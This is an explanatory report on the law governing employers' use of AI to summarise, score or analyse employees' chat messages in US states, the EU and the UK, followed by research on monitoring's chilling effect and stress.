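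Questions about health carry a further risk because the Americans with Disabilities Act restricts employers from asking whether employees have a disability and requires them to keep the answers confidential. Asking a model "Who on the team is struggling with their health?" looks like an attempt to get around that restriction. But the employer could reply that it didn't ask any employees, and courts have generally not applied the confidentiality rule to information that employees volunteer.

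Retaliation law protects people who complain about discrimination, but not about every kind of unfairness. Ruth's message about deadlines wouldn't qualify. A message saying that Martin gave the worst deadlines to the women on the team might, though her employer could argue that grumbling to Owen doesn't count as opposing discrimination. She would be much better protected once she sent a grievance about this to human resources. Under *Burlington Northern v. White* (2006), the punishment needn't be dismissal, but can be any action by the employer that might dissuade a reasonable worker from complaining. Ruth would still have to prove that her employer wouldn't have punished her if she hadn't complained.

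If Ruth sued, the audit logs she can't see might help her, because her lawyers could ask for records of who opened the summary and when. A log showing that Martin read about her complaint on Monday and cut her bonus on Tuesday would make the cut harder for him to defend.

Whistleblower laws vary more. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of public companies who report suspected securities fraud to a supervisor or a federal agency, among others. The Supreme Court held in *Murray v. UBS* (2024) that they don't have to prove that the employer meant to retaliate, only that the report contributed to its decision to act against them. California's Labor Code section 1102.5 also protects an employee whom the employer believes "may disclose" a violation of law. A California employer that asked a model which staff were likely to go to a regulator, and then dismissed them, could therefore be liable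 even if no one had reported anything.

Under the doctrine of disparate impact, a practice that doesn't single out a protected group can still be illegal if it harms one disproportionately and the employer can't show that it is related to the job and necessary for the business. Disciplining employees because of flags from toxicity or emotion models that misread African American English could violate this rule. In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority, but an executive order can't repeal the underlying statute, and employees can still bring these claims themselves.

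### California's ban on inferring emotions

California's governor signed two laws on 30 September 2026 that bear directly on chat summaries. (A third, AB 1331, began as a broader limit on workplace surveillance, but the version in GovBuddy's *AB 1331* (2026) restricts monitoring only in bathrooms.)

The signed text of AB 1883, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1883* (2026), forbids employers to use an AI surveillance tool on employees for "recognizing, or making inferences or predictions about, an individual's emotional state". It also bans collecting neural data (measurements of the nervous system). The law covers public and private employers. It sets no starting date of its own, so it takes effect on 1 January 2027, the date the law firm Barnes & Thornburg (2026) gave before the signing.

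Text sentiment analysis fits most of the definitions. A "workplace surveillance tool" is any system that collects employees' data or communications, or helps to collect them, other than by a person's direct observation. An archive that copies every DM collects communications, so it fits this definition even though the examples, which aren't exhaustive, are things like video and location tracking. The law defines AI as a system that infers from its input how to generate output, which describes a trained sentiment classifier.

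The employer has three arguments left. The first is that the software measures the tone of a text, not its author's feelings. That may work for "The server is down again", which is negative whatever the writer feels. The argument is weaker if the software uses labels such as "angry" or "frustrated", or is sold as a way to measure employees' mood.

It could also point to the words "an individual's" and argue that a chart of team morale concerns a group. But Aware labels each message before calculating any average. If the label on Ruth's DM is an inference about her emotional state, the software has made that inference even if nobody sees it. A tool that counted how often staff mentioned deadlines would be legally safer.

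The third argument applies to exports. An analyst who uploads old messages to a general-purpose model could argue that the model collects nothing, because Slack had already collected them. Employees could answer that the export and the model work together as one system. The law's wording doesn't settle this, and it doesn't define "emotional state".

The wording of a prompt can affect whether a model infers employees' feelings. To answer Benioff's question, "What are my employees upset about?", a model has to infer who is upset. The prompt "What problems have employees raised with project deadlines?" would produce much of the same information without requesting information about anyone's feelings, although the model might include it anyway.

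The safety exception is badly drafted. The law doesn't prohibit using a surveillance tool "to ensure safety, or otherwise if it does not meet the specifications" of the ban. An employer could read this as allowing emotion analysis whenever the purpose is safety, for example to predict violence. Employees could reply that this would undo much of the ban. They could also cite an April analysis by a California State Assembly committee, which described the safety exception in an earlier version of the bill as covering only tools that don't infer emotion. Employers could answer that the legislature later changed the wording. A separate exemption covers aircraft development and national security, military, space or defence work, but only where the tool is reasonably necessary to comply with a federal law or binding federal contract.

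The legislature removed two provisions that would have helped Ruth more. According to the summaries in CalMatters' *AB 1883* (2026), an earlier version would have banned employers from using surveillance tools to infer who was engaging in protected activity, a description that fits Martin's question about pay. The bill would also have let employees sue, but the California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker* confirms that Senate amendments struck that right. The Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce the law. One clause still mentions an employee recovering a penalty, so lawyers will probably argue over what is left of the right to sue.

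The penalty is up to $500 for each violation, but the law doesn't explain how to count violations. Suppose an employer scores the messages of 200 Californian employees on each of 20 working days:

one violation per employee: 200 × $500 = $100,000

one violation per employee per day: 200 × 20 × $500 = $2,000,000

### California's limit on automated discipline

From 1 July 2027, SB 947 limits how employers act on the results. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), an employer may not rely solely on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss someone. If the employer relies primarily on the system, a person must corroborate the decision. If the reviewer can't corroborate it, or finds the system's output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use the output for that decision.

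This could have protected Priya from the misleading summary of her team's thread, since a reviewer who opened the thread would see that her promise was conditional. But the law doesn't require the reviewer to open it, and allows the employer to corroborate the output with other material, including "supervisory or managerial evaluations". If Martin blamed Priya for the late report in his own evaluation, the employer could use his opinion to corroborate the summary's mistake.

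An employer that relies primarily on such a system to discipline or dismiss an employee must give her a separate written notice when she learns of the decision. She can then ask for a description of her own data that the system used, with other people's information anonymised. In an enforcement case, once someone has shown that the employer used a system, the employer must prove that it didn't rely primarily on it or that it followed the rules. This helps employees, who rarely know how the decision was made. The penalty is $500 per violation, and the Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors enforce the law.

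SB 947 also bans using these systems to infer a protected status, such as religion or disability, or to predict that workers will exercise their legal rights and to take action against them for it. It exempts the same federal aircraft and defence work as AB 1883. It also exempts workplaces whose union contract explicitly waives the law and provides protection from algorithmic management.

The law less clearly covers an ordinary chat summary. An automated decision system must issue "simplified output, including a score, classification, or recommendation", and use of that output must assist or replace human judgement and materially affect people. A label such as "possible misconduct" is clearly simplified output. Three paragraphs about Ruth are simpler than the 5,000 messages they summarise, but they aren't much like a score. Employers will argue that the legislature had rankings and ratings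 in mind, while employees will point to the word "including", which means the list isn't complete.

### Colorado and Connecticut

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) comes closest to addressing this question directly. It applies to important decisions about people, including employment decisions, made from 1 January 2027. It covers technology that "materially influences" such a decision, meaning that the output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. It does not cover using a tool to summarise information for human review, unless the system also produces a score, ranking, recommendation, classification, prediction or other inference that materially influences the decision.

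"Ruth wrote that Martin had moved the deadline" is a summary in this sense. "Ruth is disengaged and likely to resign" contains a classification and a prediction, and the law would probably apply if her employer refused her a promotion because of it. A model can easily write both kinds of sentence in the same paragraph, so an employer can't rely on the exclusion merely by calling the document a summary.

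The law entitles covered employees to notice beforehand and, within 30 days of an unfavourable decision, an explanation of the technology's part in it. They can ask to have false information corrected and for a human review, as far as that is commercially reasonable. They can't demand correction of opinions, predictions or scores. For example, Priya could have a summary corrected if it credited her with Owen's remark, but Ruth couldn't insist that the software change "disengaged" to "engaged".

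Draft regulations would strengthen these rights. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), filed in August, would require an employer that relied on an inference to identify both the inference and the personal data behind it. Where feasible, the reviewer couldn't be the original decision-maker or that person's subordinate, and couldn't use automated decision-making technology to help with the review. Ogletree Deakins (2026), an employment law firm, reports that the attorney general's office asked for comments on what "materially influence" should mean and scheduled a hearing for 26 October. The statute requires the attorney general to adopt rules on disclosures and employees' rights by 1 January.

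The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) requires notice before an employer uses automated output as a substantial factor in hiring, promotion, discipline, dismissal and certain other decisions. The notice must name the product and describe the categories and sources of personal data it uses. The law gives employees no right to human review. The governor signed it on 27 May, according to Proskauer's *Connecticut Enacts New AI Law* (2026), and the notice requirement applies to technology that employers deploy from 1 October 2027.

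Unlike Colorado, Connecticut has no general exclusion for summaries. It excludes "purely descriptive" information, but only if the employer doesn't rely on it to make or materially influence the decision. Even a neutral summary would therefore be covered by the law if it led an employer to dismiss Ruth. Connecticut also excludes decisions "made with respect to" productivity monitoring. Employers could argue that this includes dismissing someone whose messages suggest that she does little work. A narrower reading, under which the exclusion covers only decisions about how to monitor, would leave more decisions subject to the law.

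One Connecticut provision, in force since 1 October 2026, bars employers from defending themselves against a discrimination complaint by pointing out that they used automated technology, although the authorities may consider whether the employer tested it for bias.

| | California SB 947 | Colorado SB 26-189 | Connecticut SB 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts | 1 July 2027 | 1 January 2027 | Notice duties for tools deployed from 1 October 2027 |
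| Human check | Required if the employer relies primarily on the system | On request, if commercially reasonable | None |
| Notice | With the decision | Before the decision, and within 30 days after a bad outcome | Before the decision |
| Enforcement | Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors | Attorney general only | Attorney general only |
| A plain summary helps a manager plan a team meeting | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
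| An employer dismisses someone mainly because of a plain summary | Unclear | Probably not covered | Probably covered |
| An employer refuses a promotion because a model calls someone "disengaged" | Not covered | Probably covered | Probably covered |
| An employer dismisses someone mainly because a model labels her messages as misconduct | Covered | Probably covered | Probably covered |

Colorado's last entry is only "probably" because the law describes employment in terms of opportunities that create, or may create, an employment relationship. A dismissal ends that relationship. But the definition of an adverse outcome includes decisions that end access to an opportunity, and one example in the draft rules concerns a current employee who misses a promotion.

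### The federal effort to stop state AI laws

Some of these state laws may be changed or overturned. In a December 2025 executive order, President Trump called Colorado's earlier AI law "excessive State regulation" and told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that conflicted with his policy. Holland & Knight report that a large AI developer sued over the Colorado law in April 2026 and that the Justice Department intervened on its side. Colorado then replaced the law with the narrower SB 26-189. In May, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) identified the developer as xAI and warned that the company's pending case could still delay the new law's start.

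An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself. The federal government would need an act of Congress, a valid regulation made under one, or a court ruling that the state law is unconstitutional. Employers in the three states should therefore plan for the dates in the statutes. A successful challenge to Colorado's law wouldn't automatically end California's or Connecticut's, and it wouldn't affect section 7 or federal discrimination law.

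### The Meta layoff suit

Twenty-six Meta employees sued the company in July 2026 over how it selected people for layoffs. Their complaint includes allegations about messaging data, which Meta denies. The allegations don't establish that Meta used anyone's messages to choose whom to dismiss.

The new state laws start too late to help these employees with claims about layoffs in mid-2026. Colorado's applies only to decisions made from January 2027, and the California and Connecticut rules on automated decisions start even later. Such claims have to rest on older law, such as the rules against discrimination and retaliation.

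Those rules can apply to message data even if nobody reads the messages. Suppose Ruth's employer decided whom to lay off by ranking staff by how many messages they had sent in the past six months. If Ruth had been on medical leave for three of those months, she would have sent about half as many as usual and might fall to the bottom of the list. The Family and Medical Leave Act gives eligible employees unpaid leave for serious illness or a new child, and its regulations forbid employers to count that leave against them in employment decisions. To defend the ranking, her employer would have to show that it had adjusted for her absence or would have laid her off anyway.

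## What limits apply in the European Union and the United Kingdom?

In the United States, an employer that runs the chat system and warns its staff can usually read their messages. European employers also need a good enough reason, and may read only what that reason requires. The leading case is *Bărbulescu v. Romania*, which the European Court of Human Rights decided in 2017. The Court applies the European Convention on Human Rights, a treaty that binds every EU country and the United Kingdom.

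### Bărbulescu v. Romania

Bogdan Bărbulescu, an engineer in charge of sales at a private company, opened a Yahoo Messenger account at its request to answer clients' questions. The company banned personal use of its equipment, and on 3 July 2007 it told staff that it had dismissed someone for breaking this rule. Ten days later, it told Bărbulescu that it had monitored his messages. He replied that he had used the account only for work. The company then produced 45 pages of messages he had exchanged with his brother and fiancée in one week, some of them intimate. It dismissed him on 1 August.

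The Romanian courts upheld the dismissal, and in 2016 a smaller panel of the European Court of Human Rights found no violation, by six votes to one. The Grand Chamber, the Court's highest panel, then found a violation by eleven votes to six. The Court's *Monitoring of an employee’s electronic communications amounted to a breach* (2017) explains that the judges doubted whether Bărbulescu could reasonably have expected privacy under the company's rules. But they held that employees keep some right to a private life at work, whatever rules their employer sets.

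The Court ruled against Romania, not the company, because the Romanian courts hadn't properly weighed Bărbulescu's privacy against his employer's interests. They had treated a warning about personal use as a warning about monitoring. They had also accepted general reasons for the monitoring, such as protecting the company's computers, though nothing suggested that he had endangered them. Bărbulescu received no damages for distress because the Court considered its finding in his favour sufficient.

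National courts now have to weigh six factors. Suppose Ruth's employer in an EU country wants a weekly AI summary of all direct messages. Suppose also that Priya complains Martin sent her abusive messages in March, and the human resources department wants to search their conversation from that month.

| Factor | Weekly summary of all DMs | Search of Martin's messages to Priya |
|---|---|---|
| Notice before the monitoring starts | A vague line about "monitoring" may not be enough, because staff should know that the employer can access the content | A policy explaining how the employer investigates complaints would probably be enough |
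| Extent and intrusion | Everyone's private conversations, indefinitely | Two people for one month |
| Reason | General interest in morale | A specific complaint |
| Less intrusive alternatives | A survey, or a summary of public channels | Priya could supply the messages, though a search would show whether any were missing |
| Consequences for the employee | Slight if the employer only plans a meeting, serious if it disciplines someone | Possibly dismissal, but for the conduct under investigation |
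| Safeguards | Hidden names, though the software still processes every message | A named investigator, a narrow search and a chance for Martin to reply |

The search would probably pass, but the weekly summary would probably fail because the employer has a weak reason for it and good alternatives. The Court criticised the Romanian courts for ignoring how much the company had recorded, as well as what it did with the recordings. That weakens the employer's best argument for the summary, which is that no person reads the DMs. The Court doesn't appear to have ruled on AI summaries, so these are predictions.

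### Finding a lawful reason

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main data protection law and applies directly to employers. An employer that processes staff messages needs one of the six legal bases in Article 6.

Consent is usually a weak legal basis at work because it must be freely given, and employees may not feel able to refuse. If Martin asked Ruth to accept AI summaries of her DMs, she might agree only to avoid seeming difficult. She could also withdraw her consent at any time, and it wouldn't cover Owen's messages in the same conversation. In the United States, by contrast, her agreement to a monitoring policy could defeat most federal claims.

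Private employers therefore tend to rely on "legitimate interests" under Article 6(1)(f). The employer must identify a genuine interest, show that it needs the data for that purpose, and check that employees' interests don't outweigh its own. Finding out why three people resigned is a genuine interest, but reading everyone's DMs is probably not necessary for it, because the employer could ask the people who left. Even if the employer passed the test, Ruth could object under Article 21, and the employer would have to stop using her messages unless it had compelling grounds to continue.

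Exports are a particular problem under the principle of purpose limitation, which bars an employer from collecting data for one purpose and then using it for an incompatible one. If Ruth's employer keeps its Slack archive so that staff can look up past decisions, it would have to explain how searching the archive for grievances is compatible with that purpose. It would have to do the same if it kept the archive for a financial regulator.

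Under the data minimisation rule, the employer must also limit the data to what it needs. For example, to find out whether deadlines are causing trouble, it could summarise project channels and leave out direct messages. Microsoft pseudonymises names, which reduces the intrusion, but the messages remain personal data because the employer can reverse the pseudonyms.

Article 9 gives extra protection to data about health, union membership, religion, political opinions and several other subjects. Processing such data requires a further exception, and a legitimate interest isn't one. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2022 that information revealing these facts indirectly is also protected, so a message such as "I'm at the oncology clinic on Tuesday" would count. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), it held that when a company collects data in bulk and can't separate the items at the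 time of collection, Article 9 prohibits processing the whole set if any item is sensitive, unless an exception applies.

Five years of direct messages would almost certainly include some sensitive information. The employer could try to filter those messages out, as Anthropic does with restricted topics in Smart Reports, but the software has to process a message to recognise its subject. The exceptions for employment law duties and legal claims fit the inquiry into Martin's messages much better than they fit a report on morale.

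### Assessments, access requests and automated decisions

An employer must carry out a data protection impact assessment before processing personal data in a way that is likely to put people's rights at high risk. The assessment is a written analysis of why the employer needs the data, what could go wrong and how it will reduce the risks. Continuous analysis of everyone's messages would almost certainly require one. If the employer can't reduce a high risk, it must consult the regulator.

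Employers may have to carry out an impact assessment even for data about messages that doesn't include their contents. DLA Piper's *The Garante issues first GDPR fine over employees' email metadata privacy breach* (2025) describes how Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, fined the regional government of Lombardy over such data and ordered it to carry out an assessment and restrict who could see the data.

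Article 15 lets Ruth request a copy of her personal data, which would include a mood score or a summary of her complaints. The employer normally has one month to answer and can take two more if the request is complex. It can withhold material that would harm other people's rights, but it can't limit the copy to what it thinks she should want. In March 2026, the Garante fined an insurance company €50,000 for giving a former employee only the emails it considered personal when he had asked for the full contents of his work mailbox, according to DLA Piper's *Italy's data protection authority expands employee rights over corporate email accounts*.

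Article 22 restricts decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects. If a program suspended anyone whose messages exceeded a toxicity threshold, the employer would need to show that a law authorised this, a contract required it or the employee had explicitly consented. The article generally doesn't apply when a manager reads a summary and makes the decision themselves.

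Having a manager approve whatever the software recommends may not be enough to avoid Article 22. In the *SCHUFA* case (2023), the Court of Justice held that a credit agency's score was itself an automated decision because lenders relied on it so heavily. By the same reasoning, a score marking Ruth as "likely to resign" could fall under Article 22 if her employer almost always denied promotion to people with that score. It would be harder to tell whether a written summary about her counts as an automated decision.

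### What Italy's regulator has decided

The Italian scooter maker Piaggio investigated two employees in November 2022 after receiving internal reports of misconduct. It appeared to take many of the right precautions. It consulted its data protection officer, wrote down why it thought the search was justified, and had an outside firm search only those two people's mailboxes using keywords. The company collected at least 18 emails from one mailbox and 94 from the other, and dismissed both employees in March 2023.

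The Garante's *Provvedimento del 18 giugno 2026* (2026) nevertheless imposed a fine of €460,000, mainly because Piaggio backed up employees' email throughout their employment and for five years afterwards without specifying clear purposes. The search therefore included messages sent about two years before the suspicion arose. Italian courts allow this kind of investigation only with data the employer acquires after it has grounds for suspicion.

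The Garante also rejected a company policy that told staff not to expect confidentiality, citing *Bărbulescu*. It found that Piaggio had not properly explained why it kept the messages and had not answered the two employees when they asked whether their accounts were closed. It fined the company and banned access to the contents of the archived emails. Piaggio had already reduced how long it kept former employees' email from five years to three months.

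The decision concerned email, but a company that keeps every Slack message indefinitely would face much the same objection. A good reason to search the messages wouldn't necessarily justify having kept them all. Regulators outside Italy may be more lenient, because part of the reasoning depends on Italian labour law.

Italian employers may not always be able to use messages that a colleague volunteers, either. A&O Shearman's *WhatsApp, social media and employee rights* describes a case in which colleagues and others sent a company screenshots of an employee's private messages, which the company used in proceedings that ended in her dismissal. The Garante fined the company €420,000 in May 2025. Under the American Stored Communications Act, by contrast, Owen could lawfully choose to show Martin an email Ruth had sent him.

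A third case involved software much closer to a weekly mood report. Myndoor sells a plug-in that analyses messages on Slack or Teams for signs of stress. Employees choose whether to switch it on, and the results go to them. Their employer could also request a weekly report on the group's stress if at least ten workers were using the plug-in, twice the minimum group size in Microsoft's Viva Insights.

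The Garante's *Provvedimento del 14 maggio 2026* (2026) imposed no fine, because only one client had received such a report and that client couldn't identify anyone from it. The regulator warned Myndoor that future reports were likely to break the GDPR and Italian law, because some employers might be able to work out who was in the group. Italian law also bars employers from collecting information that isn't relevant to someone's work, which the regulator said includes employees' emotional state. It told Myndoor to prevent employers from learning the results even indirectly. In Italy, a stress report may therefore be unlawful even if it leaves off names and uses a minimum group size.

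### The AI Act's ban on inferring emotions

The Garante's formal warning lists only the GDPR and Italy's data protection code. Its reasoning also mentions the EU AI Act, which since 2 February 2025 has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work. PPC Land's *Italy warns AI startup Slack stress-detection plug-in may violate two EU laws* (2026) instead presents the warning as based on both the GDPR and the AI Act.

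The AI Act's ban on inferring emotions at work probably doesn't cover written messages. The ban refers to inferring "emotions of a natural person" without specifying a type of data. But in guidelines published in February 2025, the European Commission limited it to inferences from biometric data, meaning data about someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. The Commission took this limit from the Act's definition of an emotion recognition system. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* and CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices Part II* both report that, under the guidelines, inferring emotions from written text falls outside the ban.

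Under this reading, software may label Ruth's DM "angry" based on her words, but not on how she typed them. Freshfields, a law firm, lists typing style among the biometric data that the ban covers. A tool that judged her mood from her voice on a call would also be illegal, unless the employer used it for medical or safety reasons. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the Commission doesn't extend that exception to general monitoring for stress or burnout. California's new law has no biometric limit, so it covers text more clearly.

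The Commission's reading of the ban isn't settled. Its guidelines aren't binding, as Germany's Bundesnetzagentur notes in *Prohibited practices*, and the Court of Justice could read the ban more widely. The Garante, Italy's data protection authority, cited the ban in a case about text without discussing its limit to biometric data. Even if the Commission is right, software outside the ban must still comply with the GDPR.

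### When a chat tool is high-risk

The AI Act allows "high-risk" systems but attaches duties to them. High-risk workplace systems include those intended to decide on promotion or dismissal, allocate tasks according to people's behaviour or traits, or monitor and evaluate people's performance and behaviour.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) interprets the last category broadly. Although the Act's wording is "monitor and evaluate", the Commission considers either one enough. Behaviour can include how employees interact with colleagues and whether they engage with trade unions. A system stays in the category even if a person makes the final decision. A vendor can claim an exemption for narrow or preparatory tasks, but not if the system profiles people.

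The purpose for which the vendor sells the system matters most, but an employer can change that purpose. If an employer uses a general-purpose model to evaluate staff, the EU AI Act can treat the employer as the system's provider, with the much heavier duties that normally fall on the vendor.

| Use | Probably high-risk? |
|---|---|
| An assistant summarises a channel for a member returning from holiday | No |
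| A bank scans messages solely to meet financial rules | No, unless it also uses the results to judge staff |
| Software warns only Ruth that she is about to send a file to the wrong person | No |
| A tool reports each employee's tone towards colleagues to the manager | Yes |
| A chart shows the mood of a whole department | Unclear, because the category concerns monitoring "persons" |
| An employer gives a Slack export to a model and asks who is disengaged | Yes, and the employer may count as the provider |

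The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, check the quality of its data, document how it works and design it so that people can oversee it. Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026) also lists registration in an EU database among the main duties. An employer that only uses the system must follow the provider's instructions, assign trained people to oversee it and keep its logs for at least six months. The employer must also tell employees and their representatives before it starts using the system. If the system helps the employer make a decision that seriously affects an employee, the employer must tell that employee about the system's role, and the employee can ask for an explanation.

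Employers don't have to comply yet. Amendments that took effect in July postponed the start of these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The amendments also clarify a grace period, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. If a system reached the market before the deadline, private employers can generally keep using it without taking on these duties until its design changes significantly. This gives vendors a reason to launch their staff analytics before December 2027.

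The Commission's interpretation could also change. Angene (2026), in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, expected the final guidelines by the end of the year.

### The works council's power to say no

An employee's main recourse under the GDPR is to complain after the employer has acted. In Germany, employees can elect a works council, which represents them in dealings with management and can block monitoring technology before the employer uses it.

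Under section 87(1) no. 6 of Germany's Works Constitution Act, an employer needs the works council's agreement to introduce or use technical devices "designed to monitor" employees' behaviour or performance. The Federal Labour Court interprets this to cover any device capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer intends. This includes a chat system that records who wrote what and when, and software that summarises the messages. If the employer and the council can't agree, a conciliation committee with a neutral chair decides, and the council can ask a court to stop the employer from going ahead in the meantime.

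A council could use this power to obtain protections that Ruth couldn't negotiate alone. It might accept summaries of project channels but exclude direct messages, set a minimum group size, and forbid managers to use the results in disciplinary cases. It also has a right to an outside expert at the employer's expense when it has to assess AI.

A company in Hamburg let staff use ChatGPT for work through a web browser and their own private accounts. Its works council asked the Hamburg labour court to stop this, arguing that the company needed the council's agreement. The court refused in January 2024 because the employer had no access to any records OpenAI might keep of what employees typed, and so couldn't use them to monitor anyone.

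If the company supplied the accounts, the same reasoning would help the works council even if the employer never looked at the conversations, because it could obtain them.

A works council can't approve something that the GDPR forbids. The Court of Justice confirmed this in December 2024 in a case about a German company that had transferred more employee data than its works council agreement allowed while testing Workday, a personnel system. Germany's Federal Labour Court later awarded €200 to the employee who sued, because he had lost control of his data. A regulator's fine, or a works council's refusal to agree to the next system, would be a greater risk to an employer.

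In Italy, Article 4 of the Workers' Statute similarly requires an employer to get a union agreement or official permission before using tools that could monitor staff remotely. Tools that employees need for their work are exempt. Piaggio argued that this exemption covered email, but the Garante replied that the systems that collect and store the messages run separately from the employee's work and aren't necessary for it. An AI tool that summarises archived chat for managers would fit the exemption even less well.

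### The United Kingdom

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR in its own law when it left the EU, so most of the rules on purpose, minimisation and sensitive data still apply. British courts must also take the European Court's judgments into account, including *Bărbulescu*. But the AI Act doesn't generally govern a British employer's monitoring of staff in Britain, and British employees have no equivalent of section 87.

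In the UK, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) enforces data protection law. Its guidance on monitoring workers (ICO, 2023) tells employers to define a clear purpose and use the least intrusive means of achieving it. Employers must have a lawful basis, explain the monitoring in a way staff can easily understand, and keep only relevant information. If the monitoring is likely to put workers' rights at high risk, they must carry out an impact assessment first. The ICO mentions consent as one possible lawful basis, but workers in the UK would find it no easier to refuse a manager than workers in the EU.

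A weekly summary of all DMs would be hard to justify as the least intrusive means, for the same reasons as under *Bărbulescu*. The search of Martin's messages to Priya would be much easier to defend. Anyone the employer then dismissed unfairly could also go to an employment tribunal, as the two BT workers in Dundee did.

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened some of these rules. The main change for employees concerns automated decisions. From 5 February 2026, the Act removed restrictions on these decisions but required employers to have safeguards, according to Brightmine's *Data protection*. A British employer can now rely on its legitimate interests to let software make a serious decision alone. The employer must tell the employee about the decision, let her respond to and contest it, and have a person review it if she asks.

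Suppose a program automatically suspended an employee because it had labelled her messages as misconduct. In France, her employer would normally have to fit the suspension into one of the narrow exceptions in Article 22 of the GDPR. In Britain, the employer could suspend her this way but would have to give her a chance to challenge the result. Britain still applies the stricter rules if the decision uses sensitive data, such as information about health or union membership. Private messages often contain such data, so the stricter rules could cover many decisions based on them.

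The Act also created a list of "recognised" legitimate interests, including detecting crime, for which an employer doesn't have to weigh its interests against those of employees. It must still show that it needs the data. An employer might rely on this list to investigate a suspected theft, but not to find out what staff are upset about.

Employees' access requests have become somewhat easier for employers to manage. An employer only has to make a reasonable and proportionate search, and can pause the deadline while waiting for the employee to clarify the request. If Ruth asked for every mention of her in five years of Slack messages, her employer might argue that finding them all would take too much work. This argument would be hard to believe if the employer already used AI to search and summarise the same archive every week.

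## Do monitoring and AI summaries change what employees say and whom they trust?

The law mostly governs what an employer does with messages that employees have already sent. But if Ruth expects someone other than Owen to read her DM, she may never send it. Researchers have tested parts of Amba Kak's warning about this chilling effect for other kinds of workplace monitoring, but hardly at all for AI summaries of chat.

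### How a chilling effect would work

A chilling effect occurs only if Ruth believes someone may be watching, whether or not anyone is. Secret monitoring won't change what she writes until she suspects it. In the United States, her suspicion would be reasonable. *Labor as Capital* (Cullen, Li and Li, 2025) cites a 2024 OECD survey in which 55% of American firms reported monitoring the content of workers' communications.

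People are probably more cautious when they don't know who will read their messages. When Ruth sends Owen a DM about Martin, she knows how Owen will take it. If the employer also analyses DMs, her readers might include a compliance reviewer, the human resources director or Martin himself, and she would have to word her message with the least sympathetic of them in mind.

For monitoring to silence an employee, she also has to fear what a reader might do, though the consequence she fears needn't be dismissal. *Perceived organizational silence climate and turnover intention* cites interviews in which employees kept quiet because they worried about being seen as negative, damaging relationships or losing influence. Managers who ignore suggestions or treat disagreement as disloyalty can cause the same silence without any software, so a quiet channel doesn't prove that monitoring has silenced anyone.

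Ruth could respond in several ways, and her employer's archive wouldn't distinguish them well:

| Response | What Ruth does | What the archive contains |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | Tells nobody about Martin | Nothing |
| Self-censorship | Writes to Owen, "The new deadline is a bit tight" | A mild remark about a deadline |
| Moving to a personal app | Sends Owen her original complaint on WhatsApp | Nothing |

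If she moves to WhatsApp, she still has Owen's support, but her employer's picture of morale becomes less accurate. Suppose staff send 1,000 messages a week, of which 100 are negative. The employer announces that it will score their mood, and half the negative messages move to personal apps:

before: 100 ÷ 1,000 = 10% negative

after: 50 ÷ 950 ≈ 5.3% negative

The share of negative messages has almost halved, although nobody is any happier.

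### What earlier research on monitoring found

The largest body of evidence concerns electronic monitoring in general, including cameras, call recording and software that tracks performance. Two meta-analyses published in 2022 each combined the results of dozens of studies. *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees’ job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) covered 70 samples. The other is by Ravid, White and colleagues. Its figures below come from an earlier draft, *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (2020), which covered 73 samples and 17,512 people.

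Both report correlations, which run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

| | Ravid and colleagues, 2020 draft | Siegel and colleagues, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | 0.05 (−0.01 to 0.12), 37 samples | −0.01 (−0.06 to 0.03), 32 samples |
| Stress | 0.19 (0.15 to 0.23), 21 samples | 0.11 (0.05 to 0.17), 34 samples |
| Job satisfaction | −0.02 (−0.12 to 0.08), 11 samples | −0.10 (−0.16 to −0.04), 16 samples |

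Both analyses found that monitored people are somewhat more stressed and that monitoring does little or nothing for overall performance, although the draft found a small improvement on specific tasks (0.11). Job satisfaction was slightly lower under monitoring in one analysis and about the same in the other.

These effects are small. If 100 monitored and 100 unmonitored employees were ranked together by stress, a correlation of 0.11 would mean that about 54 of the monitored employees and 46 of the unmonitored ones were in the more stressed half. With a correlation of 0.19, the split would be about 58 to 42.

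The average may understate the effect in real workplaces. Siegel and colleagues found no relationship between monitoring and stress in laboratory studies, where people might put pegs in a box for five minutes, but a correlation of 0.16 in field studies. However, most field studies compared workplaces or asked employees about their own experience, without assigning anyone to be monitored, so the correlation may arise because employers with stressful jobs monitor more.

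Neither analysis can show whether people became less candid in chat. Half the studies in the 2022 analysis date from 2009 or earlier, and much of the field research took place in call centres, where work is standardised and easy to count. Ethical Systems' *Workplace Surveillance* describes a 2015 study that included chat recording. The study linked close monitoring to lower job satisfaction and weaker emotional commitment to the employer, but it grouped chat with cameras, phone recording and data entry.

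### Whether people prefer software to a human reader

An employer might argue that staff should mind monitoring by AI less than monitoring by a person, because software doesn't gossip or hold grudges. Five experiments in *Humans judge, algorithms nudge* (Raveendhran and Fast, 2021) offer some support for this. People were more willing to accept tracking by technology alone than by humans, because they worried less about being judged.

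*Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy* (Schlund and Zitek, 2024) found nearly the opposite. In two of its four experiments, university students met on Zoom to think up ideas for a theme park. The researchers told some students that a research assistant was monitoring them and others that an AI was, although the "AI Technology Feed" was only a Zoom account. After three minutes, each group received a message that it wasn't producing enough ideas. The students then worked alone for five minutes.

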